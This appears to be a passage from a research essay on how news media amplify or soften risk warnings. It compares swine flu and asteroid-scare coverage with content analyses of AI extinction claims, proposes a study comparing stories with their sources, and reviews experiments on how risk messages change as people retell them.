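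Hilton and Hunt (2010), in *UK newspapers' representations of the 2009–10 outbreak of swine flu*, expected to confirm the accusation, partly because people in their earlier focus groups had made it. They searched eight national newspapers over twelve months, found 5,647 articles that mentioned the virus and kept the 2,374 that were mainly about it. Coders rated each headline and article as alarmist, reassuring or neither. A second reader independently coded about a tenth of the articles, and their agreement score was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is acceptable for judgements of tone.

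They rated 86% of the articles as neutral and concluded that the press had not distorted the risk. Their figures also support a less favorable reading, because alarmist articles outnumbered reassuring ones by roughly two or three to one in every quarter. In the second quarter, 26% of articles mentioned deaths in Britain and 8% were alarmist, so most of the articles that mentioned deaths were not counted as alarmist. Months of plainly worded reports about deaths could frighten people even if no single article was alarmist.

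Tabloids printed more articles about swine flu than serious newspapers did, but fewer words in total. They ran 1,159 articles, nearly half the sample, averaging 208 words each. The serious papers ran 646, averaging 477 words. Tabloid readers therefore saw more headlines, but each article had less room for qualifications.

Vasterman (2013), in *Pandemic alarm in Dutch media*, analysed pandemic coverage in Dutch newspapers and on television from April to December 2009 and found it intensive and alarming. But messages from the experts and health officials whom journalists quoted were alarming about as often as the journalists' own. The Dutch press seems to have passed on its sources' alarm without adding much.

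The amount of coverage did not closely follow the number of cases. British newspapers lost interest during the autumn and barely responded to the second peak of cases in October. *Pandemic Public Health Paradox* tracked news volume, case numbers and public reactions in five European countries, and found that media attention fell long before the epidemic peaked. The newspapers may have printed too much in spring and too little in autumn, which an annual total would hide.

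Klemm, Das and Hartmann (2016), in *Swine flu and hype*, systematically reviewed earlier content analyses, searching for all the relevant studies and assessing them by the same rules. They found that the volume of swine flu coverage was immense and that its content stressed the threat more than ways for people to protect themselves. The studies conflicted on tone, and there were too few good ones to settle the matter.

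Australian television is an example of the imbalance in content. *Communicating uncertainty* identified 353 news stories and coded 3,086 statements in them. Of these statements, 63% concerned how serious the virus was, most often by giving the numbers of infections and deaths, which can be accurate and still leave viewers not knowing the odds of dying. Under 8% of the statements about seriousness were meant to calm viewers.

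Whether the press exaggerated swine flu depends on what "exaggerated" means. The press printed a great many stories and told people more about the threat than about what to do. There is little evidence that it used much more alarming language than its sources, and the most frightening British number, "up to 65,000 deaths", came from the government's adviser. Journalists who printed that number as a worst case reported it accurately, though the worst case did not happen.

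### The asteroid scare of March 1998

Asteroids are the closest parallel to AI extinction claims, since scientists warn of a small probability of mass death. Chapman (1999) estimated in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that an object more than a mile wide hits the Earth once every few hundred thousand years and could threaten civilisation. An object five to ten miles wide, which could cause a mass extinction, hits about once every 100 million years.

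The first major scare concerned 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across, discovered in December 1997. Brian Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. On 11 March 1998 he issued a circular to astronomers saying that XF11 would pass very close to the Earth on 26 October 2028. He also wrote a press sheet, in which he called a collision unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". He had not asked any outside colleague to check his work. Within half an hour the press officer of the American Astronomical Society had emailed the sheet to science journalists.

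Marsden gave no probability. Other astronomers worked one out from his figures by comparing the size of the Earth with the area in which he thought the asteroid might pass, and got at least one in a thousand. That calculation treated the area as a circle, but it was an extremely thin ellipse, more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and the Earth lay outside it. Two scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Donald Yeomans and Paul Chodas, realised this and told colleagues that evening that the chance of a collision was zero, but Marsden did not withdraw his warning.

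The next morning's New York Times put the story on its front page under the headline "Asteroid Is Expected to Make A Pass Close to Earth in 2028", according to NDTV's *An asteroid was streaking towards Earth. A collision seemed all too possible* (2017). The headline was more cautious than Marsden's press sheet, since it didn't mention a collision. That day another astronomer found the asteroid on photographic films from 1990, which allowed a much more accurate calculation. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) put the miss at about 600,000 miles, well beyond the Moon. The New York Post's headline was "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

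Many astronomers blamed the press, but Chapman thought the scientists were mainly at fault. In his view, reporters had made their usual small errors, and Marsden's standing fully justified the headlines. Chapman's account is not neutral, because he took part in these events and had pleaded with Marsden to compare notes with Yeomans. Marsden kept defending the announcement and looked for ways XF11 might have hit the Earth after all. He and Chodas eventually agreed that, before the 1990 films were found, the chance that the 2028 encounter would put the asteroid on course for a later impact had been about one in 100,000, far lower than the odds that caused the scare.

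Several magazine accounts later wrongly credited the old films with ruling out a collision, which made the affair look like ordinary science correcting itself with new data. Chapman points out that the data available in March already ruled out a collision in 2028, but no second person had done the calculation. Journalists also tended to judge the danger by how close the asteroid would come. An asteroid can pass close to the Earth on a path that cannot hit it, so a small distance does not imply a high probability of impact.

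Days before the XF11 announcement, a claim had spread online that the asteroid Icarus might hit the Earth in 2006. It produced few headlines, and Chapman supposes this was because the scientists behind it were unknown and no official body supported it. Both claims were wrong, but only Marsden's came from an official source. This is a single comparison, but it fits the claim in SARF that a prestigious source strengthens a message.

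### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already proposed a simple scale for rating possible impacts, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. After XF11 he revised it with colleagues and science journalists, and a conference in Turin endorsed it in June 1999. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the object's size, and so the damage it would do. A small asteroid gets 0 even if it is certain to hit, because it would burn up in the atmosphere.

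Journalists can use the scale to judge quickly whether a particular asteroid matters. Most asteroids never rise above 0, and level 1 is also routine. *Near miss or normal*, an article in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, suggested that a newspaper scare about a level 1 object mainly indicates a slow news day. Ratings above 1 are rare. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), the asteroid 2004 VD17 reached level 2 in 2006, and the larger Apophis reached level 4 for a week in 2004.

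Neither a scale nor a quiet release can control what people do with the information. In early 1999 the Italian astronomer Andrea Milani calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. Hoping to avoid a scare like the one caused by the unchecked XF11 announcement, he sent his paper to colleagues for checking and then put it on his website without announcing it. The moderator of an internet forum found it and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world reported the asteroid.

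### 2024 YR4

The scale had its biggest test so far in early 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. It could have devastated a city but could not have caused a global disaster. Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, calculated its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, records how the American estimate changed:

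| Date | NASA's estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Soon after discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | Level 1 on the Torino scale |
| 28 January | 1.2% | Level 3; NASA alerts other US agencies |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations cut the odds |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA reports no significant threat |

The rise worried people, and journalists kept asking why the number was changing. Astronomers can't say exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years, only that it will be somewhere in a long, thin band. If every position in the band is equally likely, the chance of a collision is roughly the share of the band that the Earth covers. A band 100 Earth-widths long gives a chance of about 1%. If new observations shorten the band to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%. Further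 observations usually leave the Earth outside the band, and the chance drops to almost nothing. On 22 January Chodas told colleagues that the odds could reach 4% or 5% before, he hoped, falling to zero. Specialists therefore knew that the odds could rise even if the asteroid was going to miss, but a reader who saw only the latest number could reasonably think the danger was growing.

Some coverage presented the change as bad news without explaining it. A British Express headline on Borzych's list, "NASA doubles chance of asteroid hitting Earth", sounds as though NASA had made the danger worse. The estimate did roughly double, from about 1.2% to 2.3%, but readers can't tell how large the risk is without the starting figure. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of no impact.

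Other stories exaggerated the damage an impact would do. In Griffin, *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids crashing*, a journalist at the Independent recalled that by February people were regularly calling the asteroid a city killer or a potential apocalypse. "City killer" is defensible for an object of that size, but "apocalypse" is not. The Tech Times went further and called it a "world breaker". The story's web address gives the year of the possible impact as 2023, two years before the story appeared, but the odds in the same line, one in 43, match the official figure at the time.

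A few errors spread by copying. According to Borzych, an amateur posted a fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might strike. A newspaper redrew it with the danger zone crossing several more countries, and some smaller papers repeated the altered version. In *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, on the British Astronomical Association's forum, an enthusiast named James described a familiar pattern in another story. He thought an astronomer's remarks about the Moon were reasonable, but that New Scientist had mildly sensationalised them before the popular press gave them "the full treatment".

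Borzych's review refers to an examination of 70 major articles and concludes that most reporting, even in minor outlets, was factual and not sensationalist. It uses the 70 articles mainly to show that the media gave the agencies substantial credit for their work. Borzych gives no coding rules and no count of sensational stories. He wrote the review for the NASA office whose communications it assesses, and it praises those communications as a success. His account of who did what is valuable, but his judgment of the coverage's tone is weaker evidence than Hilton and Hunt's coding of swine flu articles.

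### What carries over to AI

Warnings about climate change in 1986, the asteroid XF11 in 1998 and swine flu in 2009 were alarming before any journalist saw them, which is a reason to compare stories about AI with their sources before blaming reporters. Coverage of the asteroid 2024 YR4 also suggests that outlets may repeat a striking number accurately but exaggerate the outcome it refers to, much as some outlets turned Christiano's scenario of an AI takeover with many deaths into one where everyone dies.

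The greatest difference between asteroid odds and p(doom) estimates is how they are produced. At the peak of the 2024 YR4 alert, the three centres put the chance of impact at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. They used different methods on shared observations and checked one another's data, so a reporter who doubted one figure could compare it with the other two. P(doom) estimates have no agreed calculation, and no organisation is responsible for correcting them. Hinton has called such figures wild guesses, a description that would not fit the asteroid odds.

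Asteroid odds also come with a date and a clear outcome, and anyone with the training can check why new observations change them. The odds for the asteroid XF11 were wrong for about a day. If a researcher raises an estimate of AI doom from 10% to 20%, that might reflect new evidence, a change of mood or a broader definition of doom, and a reporter has to ask which.

The 3.1% estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 was the chance that it would hit if nobody tried to deflect it, and its path did not depend on what people thought of the warning. Many AI estimates depend on how fast companies build and whether governments intervene, so a warning could help to prevent what it predicts. Reporting what an estimate assumes about human choices is therefore more important for AI than for an asteroid. AI forecasts are also harder to judge afterwards. If no disaster follows a widely publicised warning, the forecast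 may have been wrong, the danger may have been real but avoided by luck, or the warning may have helped to prevent it.

A Torino scale for AI would not work in the same way. The original scale was useful because astronomers already agreed on how to calculate the probability of an asteroid impact and needed a simple way to announce it. AI researchers could agree on labels for levels of harm, which would stop some stories from turning a catastrophe into an extinction, but they would still have no agreed probability to put beside each label.

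## What content analyses of AI coverage show

Extinction takes up a small share of the news about AI. The best estimate is about 7% of the stories that report some harm from AI, or under 3% of all AI stories. But two researchers who sorted British headlines about AI from early 2023 put more than a third under "impending danger". Most of the difference comes from what each team counted as danger.

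### How often extinction comes up

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) produced the lower figure in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a global database of online news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI keywords. They kept only national news outlets, excluding any that a media-rating service classed as questionable, conspiratorial, pro-science or satirical. Most of the remaining links led to paywalls or missing pages, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

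They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list every harm that each article linked to AI. It found harms in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. Economic harms came up in 25.3% of the 16,312 articles, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Environmental harms came last, at under 2%.

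The 7.24% is a share of articles that already report a harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the full sample, which is a better guide to how often someone who reads AI news will see such a claim. Both percentages probably overstate extinction claims in the strict sense, because the category also includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. An article also counts in full even if it mentions the risk only once, near the end.

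GPT-4o made a fair number of mistakes. Across all categories it scored 0.60 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and it put about 15% of the hand-sorted harms into a plainly wrong category. The researchers reported only the six categories, including existential risk, in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had found themselves. Even so, the true share for existential risk could easily be a percentage point or two higher or lower.

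The share was 9.0% in Europe, about the same in the Middle East, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa.

Older evidence suggests that the topic grew quickly from almost nothing. A researcher writing on a University of Nottingham blog in June 2023 searched for news items on AI and existential risk and found a sudden upturn after 2018. A search of UK newspapers alone gave about 200 hits, the earliest from 2007. In Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, existential risk was the danger people most associated with AI, and it became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Public statements by experts, rather than actual disasters, drove the rise. That fits the SARF idea that a prestigious speaker can set off amplification without a hazard event.

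### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found existential risks in 9.1% of the harm-reporting articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. Outlets at both ends of the spectrum reported more AI risks overall than outlets rated least biased. The highest share for existential risks was 23.1%, among right-biased outlets in Oceania, but the sample includes very few articles from them, so a handful of stories could have produced that figure.

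The same three researchers looked at politics more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Their sample covered six countries (the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa), but they compared only left- and right-leaning American outlets, using 7,893 articles from 69 websites. They sorted harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90.

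The repository has no separate category for extinction, which it groups with chatbots that give bad answers under failures and limitations of AI systems. In this category, left-biased outlets tended to write about weak safeguards, for example remarking that ChatGPT has "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-biased outlets wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or take control of civilisation. The researchers gave examples of this difference but did not quantify it, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-biased outlets.

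Together, the two papers are decent evidence that right-biased outlets run somewhat more extinction stories, but they don't show why. The 2.3-point gap is also small next to the lead of societal risks, a broad group that includes job losses and political deception. Societal risks appeared in about half of all articles that reported harms, and outlets at both ends of the political spectrum gave them similar priority.

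### Cautious coverage in elite newspapers

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers a smaller sample in much more detail. The sample includes all 208 articles mainly about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) generally above 0.80.

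Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Few articles used the word "superintelligence", and most of those criticised the idea.

Tone depended heavily on whom an article quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such person. Articles that quoted former employees of technology companies were mostly negative, though there were only 32 such articles. Quoting these insiders may make a story more negative, but reporters may also look for them when they are already writing a critical piece.

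This was the year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of AI articles in the same three newspapers dipped after 2019 and surged in 2023. A count of extinction claims from that quiet year is therefore a poor guide to the years since.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães of that university and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen. They analysed AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They concluded that journalists had not simply hyped AI but had more often treated its arrival as unavoidable and its effects as uncertain. Magalhães argued that this served the interests of large technology companies.

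Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three papers. Some may be faithful quotations, because the study period includes May 2023, when the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk made the nuclear comparison themselves. So a newspaper can be sceptical of corporate promises and still pass on existential fears.

Earlier research also found that coverage promoted AI more than it raised alarm. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined six British outlets over eight months and found that nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nieman Lab cites a review of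 30 studies that found coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. However, *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022), an automated analysis of 3,098 stories, found that coverage became more critical as AI became more common.

### Korean news and its readers

Kim and Jung's *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (2025) applies SARF to South Korea. It covers 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI and 68,393 reader comments from Naver, the country's largest news portal, for January 2023 to June 2024. Software grouped the articles' sentences into topics, and the largest were about business, such as companies adopting AI, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, and share prices.

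Readers' largest topic was instead short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, and they also worried about cryptocurrency losses and rules for games. Kim and Jung concluded that the risks the media stressed did not always carry over to the public, which is a problem for any account in which coverage alone determines how alarmed the public is.

To compare the worries in the articles with those in the comments, researchers measured how closely each topic resembled 22 known risks of generative AI. Cybersecurity ranked highest in the articles and misuse in the comments. The measure picks up similar wording, so a story that reassures readers about cybersecurity could score as high as one that frightens them.

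None of the 22 risks is extinction, so the method could not find it. One reader predicted "a terrible world where machines overpower humans" and compared it to *Terminator*. The software assigned this comment to the topic "cryptocurrencies and damages", and Kim and Jung quote it as an example from that topic. The study can't show whether Korean readers rarely discuss extinction.

### Alarming headlines

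The argument that AI coverage is sensational rests mainly on headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 headlines about AI from UK news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them into themes. "Impending danger" was the largest theme, with 248 headlines, or 37%. Explanations of what AI is or does made up 26%, and useful applications 13%.

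Roe and Perkins defined impending danger as strongly worded warnings of imminent damage, disruption or other severe consequences. Their examples include the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and an Independent headline reporting that Elon Musk would launch a rival chatbot after warning of "annihilation". Only the second is about the end of humanity, so the number of extinction headlines must be well below 248. They did not report testing whether a second reader would have sorted the headlines the same way.

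Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared 1,682 headlines from before and after ChatGPT's release, published between June 2022 and May 2023. The headlines came from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries. Their number rose from 273 in the first six months to 1,409 in the second.

Sanguinetti and Palomo scored newspaper headlines on an "AI anxiety" index with nine components. Some components cover content, such as whether AI appears as an independent actor or as a danger to people, and others cover style, such as pronouns and easy wording that tempt readers to click. After ChatGPT's launch, the average score fell by 7% in the national papers and rose by 61% in the regional ones. Scores rose at most of the papers that had ignored AI until then, and Sanguinetti and Palomo suggested that those newsrooms had less expertise.

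That explanation is plausible, and it would matter for trade and tabloid outlets too. But the index is a loose measure, because its components are only moderately consistent with one another (reliability of 0.587 out of 1) and a headline can score high without mentioning extinction.

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) does concentrate on extinction, analysing how UK newspapers presented AI as an existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. It is a master's dissertation, published by the London School of Economics in a student series, so it carries less weight than a journal article. Horváthová picked articles from each group until new ones added no new themes, which is a sound way to find the range of arguments but not how often each appeared. She says her left-wing politics and distrust of corporate power shaped her questions.

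In her pilot study, many articles that contained the right keywords mentioned existential risk only in passing, so keyword counts can overstate how much coverage the topic gets.

The samples of Horváthová and of Roe and Perkins both end on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement. Neither sample can show how British newspapers treated that statement, the best-known extinction claim, in the days that followed.

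### Why the findings differ

| Study | Period | Material | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | Jan 2022 – Oct 2024 | Full articles that report a harm | Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.24% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Jul 2021 – Jun 2022 | Full articles in three US dailies | Threat to humanity's existence | A few of 208 |
| Roe and Perkins | Jan – May 2023 | UK headlines | Any impending danger, including job losses | 37% |
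| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Jun 2022 – May 2023 | Headlines in ten newspapers | Nine signs of "AI anxiety" | Down 7% in national papers, up 61% in regional ones |
| Kim and Jung | Jan 2023 – Jun 2024 | Korean articles and comments | 22 risks, none of them extinction | No figure for extinction |

Different definitions of danger explain most of the gap between 7% and 37%. In the sample that Allaham and colleagues collected, 16,312 of 42,853 articles (38%) reported at least one harm, almost the same share as Roe and Perkins found. The close match is partly luck, because Allaham and colleagues counted any harm, however mildly worded, while Roe and Perkins counted only alarming headlines. Still, a broad definition gives a figure in the thirties even in a sample where extinction is rare.

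Some of the difference in tone between these studies comes from the periods they cover. Sanguinetti and Palomo used the same method before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that negative headlines became more common and positive ones less so, although positive ones still outnumbered them. This helps explain why Vicsek and colleagues found so little doom in 2021 and 2022. The period can't explain why Roe and Perkins's figure differs from that of Allaham and colleagues, whose sample includes the same five months.

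The effect of reading headlines instead of whole articles is harder to judge, because none of these teams coded headlines separately from the stories beneath them. An article has far more room than a headline to mention extinction, so if the definitions were the same, a count based on articles should be higher, but here it is much lower. Headlines may still be more alarming than their stories, as the Newsweek headline about Christiano was.

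The remaining candidate is the type of outlet, which Roe and Perkins's numbers allow us to check roughly. Headlines about impending danger made up 50% of the total in the Daily Star and 29% in the Daily Mail, both tabloids, and 47% in the Times, a serious newspaper. They made up about 40% of the two tabloids' combined total of some 70 headlines, and 36% of about 500 headlines in four serious national papers (the Times, the Guardian, the Independent and the Telegraph). Because there were so few tabloid headlines, the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the tabloids could be a good deal more alarming than the serious papers or slightly less.

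### Trade, finance and tabloid titles

Few content analyses have examined the outlets where extinction claims may change most. Among outlets with their own figures, the Wall Street Journal is the closest to a finance publication. Vicsek and colleagues found that 58% of its AI articles stressed benefits and 27% stressed costs, the most favourable balance of the three newspapers they studied. It did not use more hype than the other two, and some of its articles criticised hype. Kim and Jung included business newspapers among their 115 outlets but did not report them separately.

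Kochetova used linguistic software to compare the vocabulary, imagery and values in English-language tabloid and broadsheet coverage of AI. Tabloids and broadsheets are the right outlets to compare, but Kochetova studied how they portray AI in general, not what happens to a particular claim.

Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* describes research by Mission Control, a communications firm, into AI coverage on British television and radio. The firm found that national programmes present AI as "an existential risk or flashpoint", talk stations turn those stories into phone-ins, and regional radio mostly follows the national agenda. This looks like a chain of stations in SARF's sense. However, "existential risk or flashpoint" combines two very different things, and the firm's complaint that broadcasters don't get enough positive examples suits its business of advising on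 communications.

No comparable study covers trade publications, partly because of how researchers build large samples. The filter that Allaham and colleagues used to remove corporate and technical blogs would also remove most trade publications. They could not read paywalled pages, which excludes much of the financial press. They also dropped sites rated "questionable", which may have excluded some of the more sensational ones. Their 7% is therefore an estimate for free, national, English-language news that a rating service considers reasonably respectable.

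A more basic limitation is that these researchers judged tone, and sometimes the claim itself, without comparing the story with its source. Roe and Perkins treated the headline about Musk as an example of dramatic language, although "annihilation" was a quotation. They also wrote that the imminent destruction of the world did not seem an accurate assessment of the risk, which is an opinion about the danger, not the reporting. Similarly, Sanguinetti and Palomo start from the view that portraying AI as an autonomous "alien" misrepresents it. In either study, a story that accurately quoted an alarmed scientist could score worse than one that invented a reassuring quotation.

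### A study that would compare stories with their sources

A better study would need two samples, one to measure how common extinction claims are and another to measure how they change.

For the first, researchers could list ten outlets of each type (trade, finance, tabloid and general newspapers) and build "constructed weeks" by choosing one Monday at random from the year, then one Tuesday, and so on. This keeps a single event from dominating the sample. They would read every AI story from those days, using licensed databases to get past paywalls in the financial press. The result would be a share of all AI stories, which headline studies don't provide.

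That sample would contain too few extinction stories to answer the second question. If about 3% of AI stories mention existential risk, finding 300 of them would mean reading roughly 11,000 stories for each type of outlet. The researchers would therefore build the second sample from the sources of the claims. They could list talks, papers, interviews and open letters that contain an extinction or catastrophe claim, draw 40 at random before looking at any coverage, and collect every story about them that the chosen outlets published within two weeks.

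Researchers studying how extinction claims change should search for the speaker's name and the event instead of the word "extinction". A search for that word would miss stories that softened the claim to "disruption". They would also need to save each headline when it first appeared, because websites often change them.

A target of 300 stories per type of outlet is reasonable. If tabloids dropped the condition from 75% of conditional claims and trade titles from 60%, about 150 independent stories of each type would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. But stories about the same speech resemble one another, and some share wire copy, so doubling the number is a sensible precaution.

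Coders would record the seven claim elements separately for the source, the headline and the full story. The table below does this for Dr Lind's invented claim and the simplified headline, "AI could wipe out humanity without regulation, researcher says".

| Element | Source | Headline | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Dr Lind | "researcher" | Less specific |
| Outcome | Everyone dies | Humanity wiped out | Kept |
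| Probability | About 5% | "could" | Less specific |
| Time span | By 2060 | None | Dropped |
| Conditions | Largest systems unregulated | "without regulation" | Kept |
| Mechanism | None | None | Absent from both |
| Whose belief | Lind's own | The researcher's | Kept |

Other codes would cover elements that the writer added, strengthened or weakened. Emotional wording would get a separate code, since a headline can be both shrill and accurate. The people who code the stories should not see the sources, because someone who knows that Lind said 2060 may read a date into a vague sentence. A different pair would code the sources, and the researchers would compare the two sets of codes.

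Two coders should work independently on at least a fifth of the stories so that the researchers can test their agreement. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders check whether 100 stories keep the speaker's condition. Both say yes for 20 stories and no for 65, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first coder says yes 30 times and the second 25 times. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and no 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which is close to the swine flu coders' score. Researchers normally want about 0.8, so this is too low for firm conclusions.

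Rare elements need more care because coders can agree on most headlines by chance. Suppose each coder finds a mechanism in 5 of 100 headlines, but they agree on only 2 of them. They then agree about 94 headlines, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. The study should report agreement for each element, because an average could hide poor agreement on the most important ones. The hardest element to code would probably be whose belief the claim is. If the coders can't agree on an element after training, the researchers should rewrite the rule or drop the element.

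A language model could extend the coding to more stories, but only for elements on which it matches the human coders. GPT-4o scored 0.60 with one set of categories and 0.90 with another, so its accuracy depends heavily on the categories used.

Coders would also note which outlet or agency each story credits, to find out where a change happened. A tabloid that copied a mistake from a wire report should not be counted as having introduced it. Coders would treat press releases as separate versions, with the full speech or paper as the source.

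The study also needs a comparison with claims that are not about doom. The researchers could apply the same procedure to hopeful forecasts, such as a company head's claim that AI could cure most diseases within a decade if regulators cooperate. If writers drop the "if" equally often from hopeful and frightening claims, they probably just tend to shorten claims. If they drop it more often from frightening ones, that would be evidence that they prefer alarm. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, found that coverage of big data and of generative AI shared some themes, such as "revolutionary", while others appeared in coverage of only one. A codebook with a shared core would let researchers extend the comparison to other technologies.

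## What happens to a message when it is retold

Researchers have two main ways to compare a message with its source. In a transmission chain, one person reads something and tells a second person about it, the second tells a third, and so on. Because the researchers have the original, they know that any change happened in the retelling. The other method compares published news stories with the press releases or research papers behind them.

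The main studies of both kinds are about health, chemicals and nuclear power. None of them used an AI extinction claim, so they can show how retelling tends to change a warning, but not how often it has changed warnings about AI extinction.

### Chains of people

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is in dispute, passed from person to person. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of the chemical, then discussed it with a second person, who had read nothing. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains, most with about ten people, and transcribed every conversation.

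One study followed 61 separate pieces of information through chains of conversations. In the chain it describes in detail, the first conversation contained 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the second conversation and only three reached the last, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two conversations. After that, each piece had roughly a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, whatever kind of information it was. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

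As the message was retold, sentences suggesting that triclosan was safe disappeared faster than sentences suggesting that it was dangerous. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, about 11% of the reassuring statements and 24% of the alarming ones remained by the tenth person. Since both kinds declined, the message became more alarming mainly because the reassuring statements dropped out sooner.

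Most participants shifted the message towards danger, but some shifted it the other way, and participants' own views partly explained the direction (the correlation was a modest 0.25). Listeners moved slightly less than halfway from their earlier opinion towards the tone of what they heard. That figure is rough because participants had no earlier opinion of triclosan, so the researchers used their views on chemicals in food and cosmetics instead.

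The researchers then put both habits into a computer simulation. A neutral message soon became alarming when worried people passed it on, but could shift in either direction by chance when neutral people did. If AI claims behave like this, the same claim could become more frightening among people who already fear AI and milder among people who don't, which would produce both the amplification and the attenuation that SARF describes.

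In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether the topic affects how a message changes when it is retold. They compared food additives with nuclear energy, a "dread risk", which people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Human extinction fits that description better than almost anything else. The 154 participants formed 14 chains, each eight people long, and passed on their messages in writing. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words of balanced material from sources such as the BBC and the Daily Mail.

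At each step, people dropped more than a third of the statements and distorted more than 40% of them. Negative statements made up 74% of the nuclear chains and 65% of the food chains. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains but did not reliably rise along the food chains, and Jagiello and Hills concluded that dreaded topics become negative faster. But a direct test of whether the two topics followed different paths found no significant difference. With only seven chains per topic, the study could easily have missed one.

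Jagiello and Hills also tested whether reintroducing the original articles would correct the drift. In each chain, one sixth person received only the fifth person's message, while another also received the articles. Seeing the articles cut distortion from 61% to 20%, but it did not significantly reduce the negativity of what people wrote. In the nuclear chains, even the people who saw the articles were more negative than the first person had been. Jagiello and Hills suggest that readers had already learned from the fifth person's message which facts to look for. Because the sample was small, this is weak evidence that returning to the source never restores the balance. It does suggest that a journalist who checks the source may get the facts right and still keep the tone of the story they are rewriting.

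Participants who said they knew more about the topic passed on messages that were less negative and changed their own minds less, although the effect on messages was not clearly different from zero in the nuclear chains. This is a small reason to expect specialist reporters to add less alarm than non-specialists.

In a third, much larger experiment, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017, *The sky is falling*) had 92 chains of four people pass on a story that contained good, bad and ambiguous events. Bad events survived better than good ones, and people gave the ambiguous events a more negative meaning with each retelling. Something similar could happen to words such as "takeover" or "doom", which can mean extinction or something less severe. Another experiment, *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, also found that negative emotional information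 was among the best preserved, while positive emotional information had no such advantage.

Fear in the person retelling the story doesn't seem to cause this. According to *The sky is falling*, Cognition and Culture's journal-club note on the experiment, Bebbington and colleagues used videos to raise or lower participants' anxiety. They predicted that anxious participants would pass on more bad news, but this did not happen. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports the opposite of that prediction in its title.

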